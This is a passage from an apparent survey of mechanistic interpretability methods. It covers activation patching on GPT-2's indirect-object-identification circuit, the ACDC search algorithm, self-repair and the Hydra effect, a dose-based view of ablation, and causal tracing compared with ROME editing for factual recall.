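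### When the negative name movers disappear

When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John", they detected both negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, by logit difference and KL divergence, but only 10.7 by probability. The swap left "Mary" with a probability of only 3 per cent. A head had to lower that by 2.7 percentage points to pass the cut-off, and 11.10 lowered it by 2.2. When they used noise instead, "Mary" started at 13 per cent, which left enough room to detect both heads by probability.

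They then used Wang and colleagues' corruption, which replaced the original names with three unrelated ones. This lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.05 per cent. The probability metric now detected neither negative name mover, though logit difference still could.

The fact that probability cannot fall below zero doesn't explain every miss. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first-clause names, KL divergence also missed the two negative name movers, even though it can rise without limit as a patch makes the output worse. Logit difference detected both heads under every corruption in the table, while each of the other measures missed both under at least one.

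### The ACDC algorithm

Patching heads one at a time shows which heads matter but not how they connect. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the whole model and removes edges:

1. Choose a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts, the kind of component to use as nodes, and a threshold τ. Store the model's activations on the corrupted prompts.
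2. Start with every edge in place and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, take the incoming edges one by one, beginning with those from the latest layers. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the reduced graph. If the cut has raised it by less than τ, leave the edge cut for good. Otherwise put the edge back.
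5. Stop when every component has had its turn. The edges that remain are the circuit.

For example, suppose τ is 0.05 and the KL divergence so far is 0.20. If cutting an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the search removes the edge because the increase of 0.03 is below τ. It then keeps the next edge if cutting it would raise the divergence to 0.30, an increase of 0.07. Each test starts from the graph left by the earlier cuts, so the order of the tests can affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments.

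A search can also miss heads whose effects are small individually but large together. *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, Conmy's post about an early prototype, gives the example of five heads that each add 1 to the output. With a threshold of 2, the search leaves out all five, although together they produce the whole result. The prototype built its circuit up from the output, while ACDC cuts the full model down. ACDC has the same weakness because it compares each cut only with the graph just before it, so small losses can add up.

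### Which heads ACDC recovers

For their main IOI run, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template, three-name corrupted prompts, KL divergence and a threshold of 0.0575. The search took eight minutes and kept nine heads, all in the published circuit. They included name movers and S-inhibition heads but no negative name movers. Conmy and colleagues list the previous token heads as recovered in one passage and as missing in another.

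Lowering the threshold to 0.00398 left 443 of the model's 32,923 edges. This circuit contained both previous token heads and negative name movers, but also many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. If they were right to leave those heads out, the threshold that recovered the negative heads also included heads that don't belong in the circuit.

With logit difference as the metric, ACDC did not find the negative name movers at any threshold. This version removes an edge unless cutting it lowers the logit difference by at least the threshold τ. Cutting an edge from a negative name mover to the output raises the logit difference, so ACDC removes the edge however small τ is. KL divergence penalizes a circuit for being more confident in "Mary" than the full model is, so ACDC may keep the edge under that metric.

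The same rule can produce circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's. The model's was 3.55, while some of the small IOI circuits reached more than 15. Conmy and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the search match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it. The circuit's logit difference then swung between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run. Whenever it was above 3.55, removing a useful head brought it closer to the target, so the search removed heads it would otherwise have kept.

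To compare settings without picking one threshold, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC over a range of thresholds and checked the edges against the published circuit, which they wrote out as 1,041 edges. They scored each setting by the area under a curve. A score of 1 means that some threshold separates the published edges perfectly from the rest, and random choice would score about 0.5.

| Metric | Corrupted activations | Zero ablation |
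|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.447 |

Changing either setting alone reduced agreement with the published circuit to near chance. Zero ablation lowered the score for subnetwork probing as well as for ACDC. With KL divergence, subnetwork probing, which uses training to decide which components to keep, fell from 0.823 to 0.486. For zero ablation on this task, Conmy and colleagues report only scores, so their results don't show which head classes dropped out.

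These scores measure agreement with a circuit that itself depends on the choices made in finding it. Wang and colleagues used three-name prompts both to find heads and to ablate them, and the corrupted activations here also came from three-name prompts. Zero ablation also removes constant outputs, so it may have led the search to edges that matter for a different reason. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuit probably includes some unnecessary edges and lacks some important ones, but it is still commonly used as a benchmark. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six search algorithms by measuring how much their highest-scoring heads overlap with the published classes.

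### Head classes by method

The next table compares four of Zhang and Nanda's combinations with the automated searches. The numbers are head counts, for comparison with the 26 heads in the published circuit, and "not stated" means the search results have no separate count for that class.

| Head class | Second "John" swapped, logit difference | Second "John" with noise, KL divergence | First-clause names replaced, logit difference | First-clause names replaced, probability | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC or prototype, logit difference |
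|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | found (1 of 3) | missed | found (3 of 3) | found (1 of 3) | found | found |
| S-inhibition | found (3 of 4) | found (2 of 4) | missed | missed | found | found (8.6) |
| Induction | found (1 of 4) | found (1 of 4) | missed | missed | not stated | found (5.5) |
| Duplicate token | missed | found (1 of 3, as harmful) | missed | missed | not stated | not stated |
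| Previous token | missed | missed | missed | missed | found at the low threshold | found (4.11) |
| Negative name mover | found (2 of 2) | found (2 of 2) | found (2 of 2) | missed | found only at the low threshold | missed |
| Backup name mover | missed | missed | missed | missed | not stated | not stated |

In the last column, the classes marked as found come from Conmy's prototype, which kept a connection if patching it changed the logit difference by at least 7 per cent. The miss comes from ACDC itself. The table has no zero-ablation column for either search because there are no results by class.

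No class of heads appears in every column. Name movers are the most stable, since Zhang and Nanda missed them in only two of their twelve combinations and both automated searches found them. S-inhibition heads appeared in both automated searches and whenever the second "John" was corrupted, so finding them depends mainly on which token the researcher changes. Finding negative name movers depends mainly on the metric and the threshold. Backup name movers never appeared in Zhang and Nanda's lists, as expected, since they mostly start working after the name movers are ablated.

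Results differ between heads of the same class. Head 7.3, one of the four S-inhibition heads, is missing from the circuit in all twelve combinations, and 5.5 is the only one of the four induction heads that ever appears.

### Adding the heads behind the model's errors

The mix of prompts also affects which heads look necessary. GPT-2 small gets nearly all IOI prompts right, so a head that matters only when the model is wrong has little effect on a search that averages over them. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether IOI circuits reproduce the model's mistakes. The model preferred the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 test prompts. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the published circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong.

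When the model makes an error, it usually prefers the wrong answer only slightly, so a small change can reverse it. But when Zhang and colleagues compared errors only with correct answers that were equally close, the circuit still reproduced 94.9 per cent of the correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors. A circuit they found with ACDC and KL divergence did no better, reproducing 11.8 per cent of the errors. KL divergence also counts departures from the model's wrong answers, but the model answered only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts wrongly.

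In a follow-up with ACDC, they gave the errors half of the total weight. The share of errors reproduced rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. But the rarity of errors can't be the only reason circuits reproduce them poorly. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the language model Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4 per cent of the prompts used for the search, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the model's edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of its right answers and only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones.

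Zhang and colleagues then looked for heads missing from the published IOI circuit. They started with its 26 heads at their published positions and considered 3,574 additions, each a head at a particular token position. In each round, they used gradients to estimate which additions would help most. They tested the top 4 individually and in pairs, tested the top 4, 8 and 16 as groups, and kept whichever option scored highest.

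The score was the share of errors reproduced, minus eight times any loss of agreement on correct answers beyond half a percentage point, minus a small penalty for each added head. An addition that raised the share of errors reproduced by 10 points but lowered agreement on correct answers by 1 point would therefore gain 10 − 8 × 0.5 = 6 points before the size penalty. The search also removed earlier additions if this did not lower the score, but it never removed any of the original 26 heads. A final step pruned the extension further while keeping at least 90 per cent of the improvement on errors.

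The final circuit had 89 head positions, while the published one had 26. On a new set of 26,000 prompts, which included 225 errors, the final circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors, compared with 14.2 per cent for the published circuit. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. With only two candidate names, any change that makes a circuit choose the wrong one more often will also reproduce some errors. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues gave the published circuit a constant push towards the repeated name, just strong enough to cause the same loss on correct answers. With this push, the published circuit reproduced only 20.4 per cent of the errors. Random extensions of matching structure reproduced between 17.3 and 41.3 per cent.

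Some of the added heads supply information about the object being given. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the object is "bone" and the right answer is "Sara". Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the circuit reproduced only after the heads were added, and replaced what those heads read at the object's position with the content for "snack". The circuit then chose the right name in 107 cases. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the same replacement removed 68 of these corrections. Much of the effect therefore passes through heads already in the published circuit.

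A second group of added heads, 0.1, 0.10, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, is in the first layer and acts at the position of the right name. The published circuit includes 0.1 and 0.10 only at the second mention of the repeated name, and omits the other three. Together with later MLP layers, these heads change the keys that the name movers use to find the right name. The ordinary name movers then retrieve it less and the negative name movers retrieve it more. Putting only the changed keys into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

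The search could not remove any of the original 26 heads, so it can show that the published list is too short but not that every head on it is needed. The improvement depends partly on the ablation. Zhang and colleagues chose the additional heads under mean ablation. Under resampling, adding these heads raised the share of errors reproduced from 40.9 to 60.9 per cent, about a third of the gain under mean ablation, and raised agreement on correct answers from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent. On 5,200 new prompts under mean ablation, the additions lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half point the researchers had allowed.

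## Heads that seem to compensate when another head is removed

Ablating all three name movers at once hardly lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference on the IOI task, although Wang and colleagues had seen it fall sharply when they patched only these heads' direct path to the logits. Both results can be true because other heads contribute more after the ablation, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair makes an ablated component look less important than it is in the intact model, so a search that removes components when doing so barely changes the metric may discard one that normally contributes a lot to the output.

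### Total effect and direct effect

The total effect of an ablation is the change in output when every later component recomputes its output from the altered residual stream. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original outputs, so that only the ablated component's term drops out of the sum that forms the residual stream. Researchers calculate a head's direct contribution to a token's logit by taking the dot product of the head's output and that token's vector in the unembedding matrix, keeping the scaling factor of the final layer normalisation fixed.

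Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair after ablating a head as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it removes all of that but lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit fell by 0.7 instead, self-repair would be −0.2, meaning that later components had relied on the head's output and contributed less to the logit without it.

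In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers are the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the clause. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behavior came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks that still work without them.

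### The Hydra effect in factual recall

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole layer with its output on other prompts from the dataset. They used 15 of these other prompts because single replacements gave noisy results.

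McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

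The late MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the top token, partly undoing what the attention layers had added. After the ablation, they lowered it less. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 1 in response. If the researcher ablates the attention layer, the MLP layer stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. Half of the loss seems to have been repaired, although no other component has started doing what the attention layer did.

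McGrath and colleagues measured the whole response by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The response was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit between an attention layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers subtracting less. When the ablated layer was earlier in the network, a larger share came from attention layers adding more.

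DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favour models that tolerate the damage.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained part of the repair in the IOI circuit by working out what negative name mover 10.7 does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes the correct "war" more likely. This description fitted 80 per cent of a sample drawn from the 5 per cent of text completions on which the head had the largest effect.

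They then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the KL divergence this caused with the divergence from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. The partial ablation caused 23.1 per cent as much divergence as the full one, so they attributed the other 76.9 per cent of the head's effect to copy suppression.

On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 respond by lowering its logit. Ablating the name movers leaves these two heads much less to suppress, so the logit recovers some of its loss. McDougall and colleagues divided the change in the two heads' contributions by the total change in all later components, and found that the two heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. The two heads also affect each other this way, since ablating 10.7 leaves more for 11.10 to suppress.

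The backup name movers, by contrast, raise the logit of any name they attend to, and the name movers' output makes them attend less to "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backup heads respond to the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Removing this part from the backup heads' input made little difference to most of them, so those heads must respond to something else in the name movers' output, which the study did not identify.

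### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. In Pythia-1B, for example, they used a million tokens from the model's training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and too varied to fit a simple rule. Even for the same head, it ranged from almost no repair on some tokens to overcompensation on others, where ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect, but this effect had no clear relation to how the logit changed after ablation.

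Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, which nobody had designed as a backup. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

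(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S is 2 per cent larger than S′. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2 per cent change in scale alone makes it look as if more than half of the head's contribution had been repaired.

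Rushing and Nanda could isolate this mechanism in Pythia models, where a layer's attention heads and MLP work in parallel. No component follows a head in the last layer, so any repair must come from the normalisation. They estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, after capping each token's value between 0 and 100 per cent. Elsewhere they describe the 30 per cent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They advise treating the number as a rough indication.

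The strength of this effect depends on the replacement value. For head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, the scaling factor shrank on 91 per cent of the selected tokens under resampling, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been helping to predict the token. Zero ablation also changes the length of the residual stream most and can put the model into a state that no input produces, so Rushing and Nanda advise researchers either to avoid it or to freeze the normalisation factor.

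They also traced the MLP response that McGrath and colleagues had found to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. But different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

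Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they will still stand out even if ablation understates their effects by a large fraction. The argument is weaker for components near the cut-off, and for narrow tasks such as IOI, where the repair was nearly complete.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers do the same kind of work, each improving on the prediction it receives. A head would do a task if its input still carried the signal that the task was undone, and an earlier head that had finished the task would remove that signal. The backup name movers fit this explanation, because they also move names on ordinary text, and they start doing so on the IOI task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Other heads don't fit it. Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of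 repair for previous token heads or induction heads, and they regard the S-inhibition heads as too specialised for other layers to duplicate.

### Placing every ablation on one scale

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes one. It argues that the compensating components always counteract the ablated component in proportion to its signal, and that ablation merely removes this opposition.

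Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the margin by which a model favoured the right verdict, defined as the average logit of the words for that verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removed between 53 and 57 per cent of the margin.

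The scale starts from the core's activation a on a prompt and its activation a′ on the partner. The midpoint, m = (a + a′)/2, is what the two prompts share, and the contrast, Δ = a′ − a, is what separates them. If a researcher replaces the activation with any value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Leaving the activation unchanged (v = a) gives a dose of +1, and replacing it with the partner's activation gives −1. At the midpoint between the two activations, the dose is 0 and the core carries no information about the verdict.

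This made-up example shows where the usual ablations fall. In the first pair, a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. In the second pair, it is 3.2 on the true statement and 2.8 on the false one. Both pairs have a midpoint of 3, and the average over the whole dataset is 3.4. The doses are for the true statement.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
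|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | 1 or 2.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.5 | −15 |
| Mean ablation | 3.4 | +0.2 | +2 |
| Resampling from a prompt with activation 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −5 |

Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the first true statement, instead of removing it as intended. On the false statement of the same pair, the dose is +1.5, so zero ablation strengthens the signal for "false". Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the dataset is balanced, but it can be far from neutral when the two activations in a pair are close together. With resampling, the dose depends on which prompt the researcher happens to draw. None of the three methods lets the researcher choose the dose, and each gives different prompts different doses.

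### The law and its fit

Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a series of doses and measured what a later component contributed at each one. They did this by replacing the later component's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where they had set the core to the same dose of the partner's own signal. The contribution E is the margin lost through this second replacement. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose that

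E = own + γ × λ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal more strongly as the signal grows. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

For example, a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2 contributed −1.42 on true statements in the intact model and +0.47 after the core was fully reversed. A line through these two points has slope γ = −0.95 and intercept own = −0.47, so the neuron still opposes the right verdict when the core is neutral and starts to support it at a dose of about −0.5. By then the core favors the wrong verdict, so the neuron is still opposing the core, as it did in the intact model. Over the same range, the contribution of the strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5 rose from −2.86 to −0.50. All of its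 apparent compensation was reduced opposition to the right verdict, which it supported only at doses beyond −1.

The study covered 81 components that could respond to the core. Most were single neurons, and the rest were directions in the weights of attention heads or MLP layers. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off for significance. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity, so the proportions might not hold for the rest of the network.

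They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 per cent of a component's range of response, and the lines explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. These fits needed separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With a single value, the fit for Mistral was worse than predicting the average. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't rule out other smooth curves. The response also levels off beyond −1.

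Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. The results are compatible because replacing an activation with another natural value doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm. The Gemma-2 neuron's contribution also changed from negative to positive, which rescaling can't cause.

### From switching on to releasing

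An ordinary ablation compares the intact model with one altered state, so it cannot show how a head's contribution changes between the two. Suppose a head contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is reversed. It might be a backup that stays idle until the signal drops below some level. Or it might follow the law with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5, in which case it contributes 0.25 at a dose of +0.5, 0.5 at neutral and 0.75 at −0.5. In the second case the head was never idle, but its own support for the answer and its opposition to the core cancelled out in the intact model.

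Ahmad and colleagues found the graded pattern on the IOI task too. Their intervention could reach ten heads in GPT-2 small, and seven of them followed the law. All seven opposed the name movers' signal. This agrees with what McDougall and colleagues had found for both kinds of repairing head. When the name movers predict a name, the negative name movers suppress it more and the backup heads copy it less. The law describes both mechanisms with one equation, but it does not explain how each head does it.

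The law also doesn't explain why training produces components that compensate. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensation in the models before instruction tuning, so it arises during pretraining. The strength of the coupling, γ, can be partly predicted from the weights. It tends to be greater when a component's inputs line up more closely with what the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This predicts the order of the couplings but not their exact size or sign. In models with two core neurons, changing both at low doses moved the later components by more than the sum of the separate effects, which a separate line for each core neuron would not predict.

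Uneven ablation strength might explain why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair so noisy, but the tests so far cover only true-or-false judgments and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Measuring that strength requires a paired prompt with the opposite answer, which a random passage of text doesn't obviously have.

The evidence for the law comes from Ahmad and colleagues' own experiments. They promised to release their code and the results of each run with the final version of the paper, which would make exact replication easier. The closest independent result they cite is a concurrent study by Vaidyanathan and others, which found that patching effects on the IOI task include interactions between components that grow linearly with the size of the patch. This supports a graded response but does not test the law.

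## Where factual recall appears under noise and under token replacement

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using Gaussian noise to corrupt prompts and find where a language model keeps facts. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Most later experiments with other corruptions and models also placed recall in the early and middle layers at the subject's tokens, but the sharp peak in the measured effect at the middle MLP layers varied much more.

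### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing is activation patching that adds noise to the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") instead of replacing tokens in the prompt. The standard deviation of the noise was three times that of the token vectors. An activation's effect is how much restoring its original value raises the probability of "Seattle".

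The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, so a restoration could recover about 18.5 percentage points. The table shows where the recovery was largest.

| What they restored | Where the effect peaked | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
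| Attention outputs of ten layers, at the subject | last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers, anywhere | last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

Meng and colleagues expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, but the early peak at the subject was new. They used windows of ten layers for MLP and attention outputs because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. Restoring the residual stream at a single layer works better because the stream includes everything earlier layers added.

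To check the role of the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the last subject token but froze the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, so their influence must have passed through the MLP layers above them. Restoring higher layers still had an effect. Freezing attention outputs instead produced no such difference between low and high layers.

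They proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds remembered properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the summed outputs to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

The pattern looked similar in smaller versions of GPT-2 and in two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. It also held with other noise distributions and with noise added to the token after the subject. But all these checks used noise rather than replacing the subject with another one. Individual facts could deviate from the average. For a prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the last token of the name.

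### Another subject instead of noise

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts of equal length. One pair was "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt served as the corrupted version of the other. For comparison, they also corrupted the prompts with noise, as Meng and colleagues had done.

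Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they had corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they had replaced the subject, whether they measured probability or logit difference. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement. In GPT-2 large, the effect was again more concentrated in the early and middle MLP layers under noise. The first three layers of GPT-2 XL also showed large effects, but Zhang and Nanda disregarded these because the first MLP layer strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task.

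The two corruptions move the logit difference by different amounts, but this alone doesn't explain the gap. GPT-2 XL's average logit difference on these facts was 6.85, and replacing the subject turns it into −6.85. Suppose a window of MLP layers contributes 1 to the difference with the original subject and −1 with the replacement. Restoring the window then recovers 2 of 13.7 units. If noise reduces both the logit difference and the window's contribution to zero, restoring the window recovers 1 of 6.85. Both are 14.6 per cent, so the two peaks would be equally high if contributions simply added up.

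Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into abnormal states, as in their IOI experiments, but they don't claim that the peak under noise is an illusion. The results may also differ because the two corruptions remove different information. Replacing Honus Wagner with Don Shula preserves the information that the subject is a sportsman, which noise may destroy. Restoring MLP layers that identify the kind of subject would then help only under noise.

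Token replacement sometimes gives a sharper result than noise. When Zhang and Nanda tested addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the effects in the MLP layers were up to four times more concentrated when they replaced the numbers than when they added noise. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied tokens that make a model switch from English to French. At early layers, restoring activations recovered much less after noise than after replacement with neutral words. The paper's explanation is that noise damages the trigger tokens so badly that attention heads in layers 4 to 7 can't combine them, even if the researcher restores the clean activations at another position.

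### Probability, logit difference and the last subject token

Zhang and Nanda then restored windows of five MLP layers at every token position in GPT-2 XL. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
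| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Under noise, which tokens look more important depends on the metric. The last subject token has the larger total when measured by probability, but the middle tokens do when measured by logit difference. In GPT-J, the last subject token also stood out more by probability than by logit difference, under both noise and token replacement.

Probability exaggerates differences between strong and weak effects when the right answer starts out very unlikely. Adding 2 to the logit of an answer at 0.1 per cent raises its probability by 0.6 percentage points, while adding 4 raises it by 5.1, about eight times as much. This may partly explain why the last subject token stands out more when effects are measured by probability.

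Compared with adding noise, replacing the subject weakened the peak across layers but made the last subject token stand out more, on both metrics. The ratios behind this comparison include the first few layers, so they don't measure only the middle-layer peak. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also adds noise, but measures the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. It studies mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP blocks.

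### Why a window can show more than its layers

Meng and colleagues plotted each window's result at a single layer near its middle, so the peak at layer 17 is the joint effect of layers 13 to 22. To test whether these effects could be the sum of many small ones, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP layers one at a time and added up the results over the same windows. Under noise, measured by probability, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. They also gave no strong peak in the middle layers when the subject was replaced or when the metric was logit difference.

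Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons for the gap. First, if a researcher restores only one layer, the next MLP layer still reads a partly corrupted stream and adds a corrupted output to it. Restoring the whole window replaces those outputs too. Second, the layers may have a joint effect that none has alone. For example, a later attention head might copy the answer only if several MLP layers have contributed to it. Restoring any single contribution would then have no effect, even though restoring them all would bring back the answer.

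A third reason is that measuring effects in probability can make restoring several layers together look stronger than the sum of restoring each one alone, even if the layers don't cooperate. Suppose five MLP layers each add 0.4 to the logit of the right answer, which starts at a probability of 8 per cent. Restoring one layer raises the probability by about 3.5 points, so the five separate effects add up to 17.4. Restoring all five together adds 2 to the logit and raises the probability by 31.1 points, 1.8 times as much. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a gap of at least 20 per cent between the two across their combinations of metrics, corruptions and window sizes.

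A window effect is therefore evidence about a group of layers and doesn't locate factual recall in a single layer. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

### Tracing and the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues also tested their hypothesis by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), alters the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the layer produces a new vector for a particular subject. They choose that vector to make the model give a new answer, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. They took the success of these edits as support for their account of where models store facts.

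If causal tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact using noise and windows of five MLP layers, and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by dividing the rise in the false answer's probability by the largest possible rise, so an increase from 2 to 51 per cent would score 0.5.

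At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect increased this to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits within that range still changed them.

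One limitation is that ROME's scores varied little. They averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so the strong effect of layer choice may come largely from failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Over all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship between tracing results and editing success was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the editing task most similar to causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

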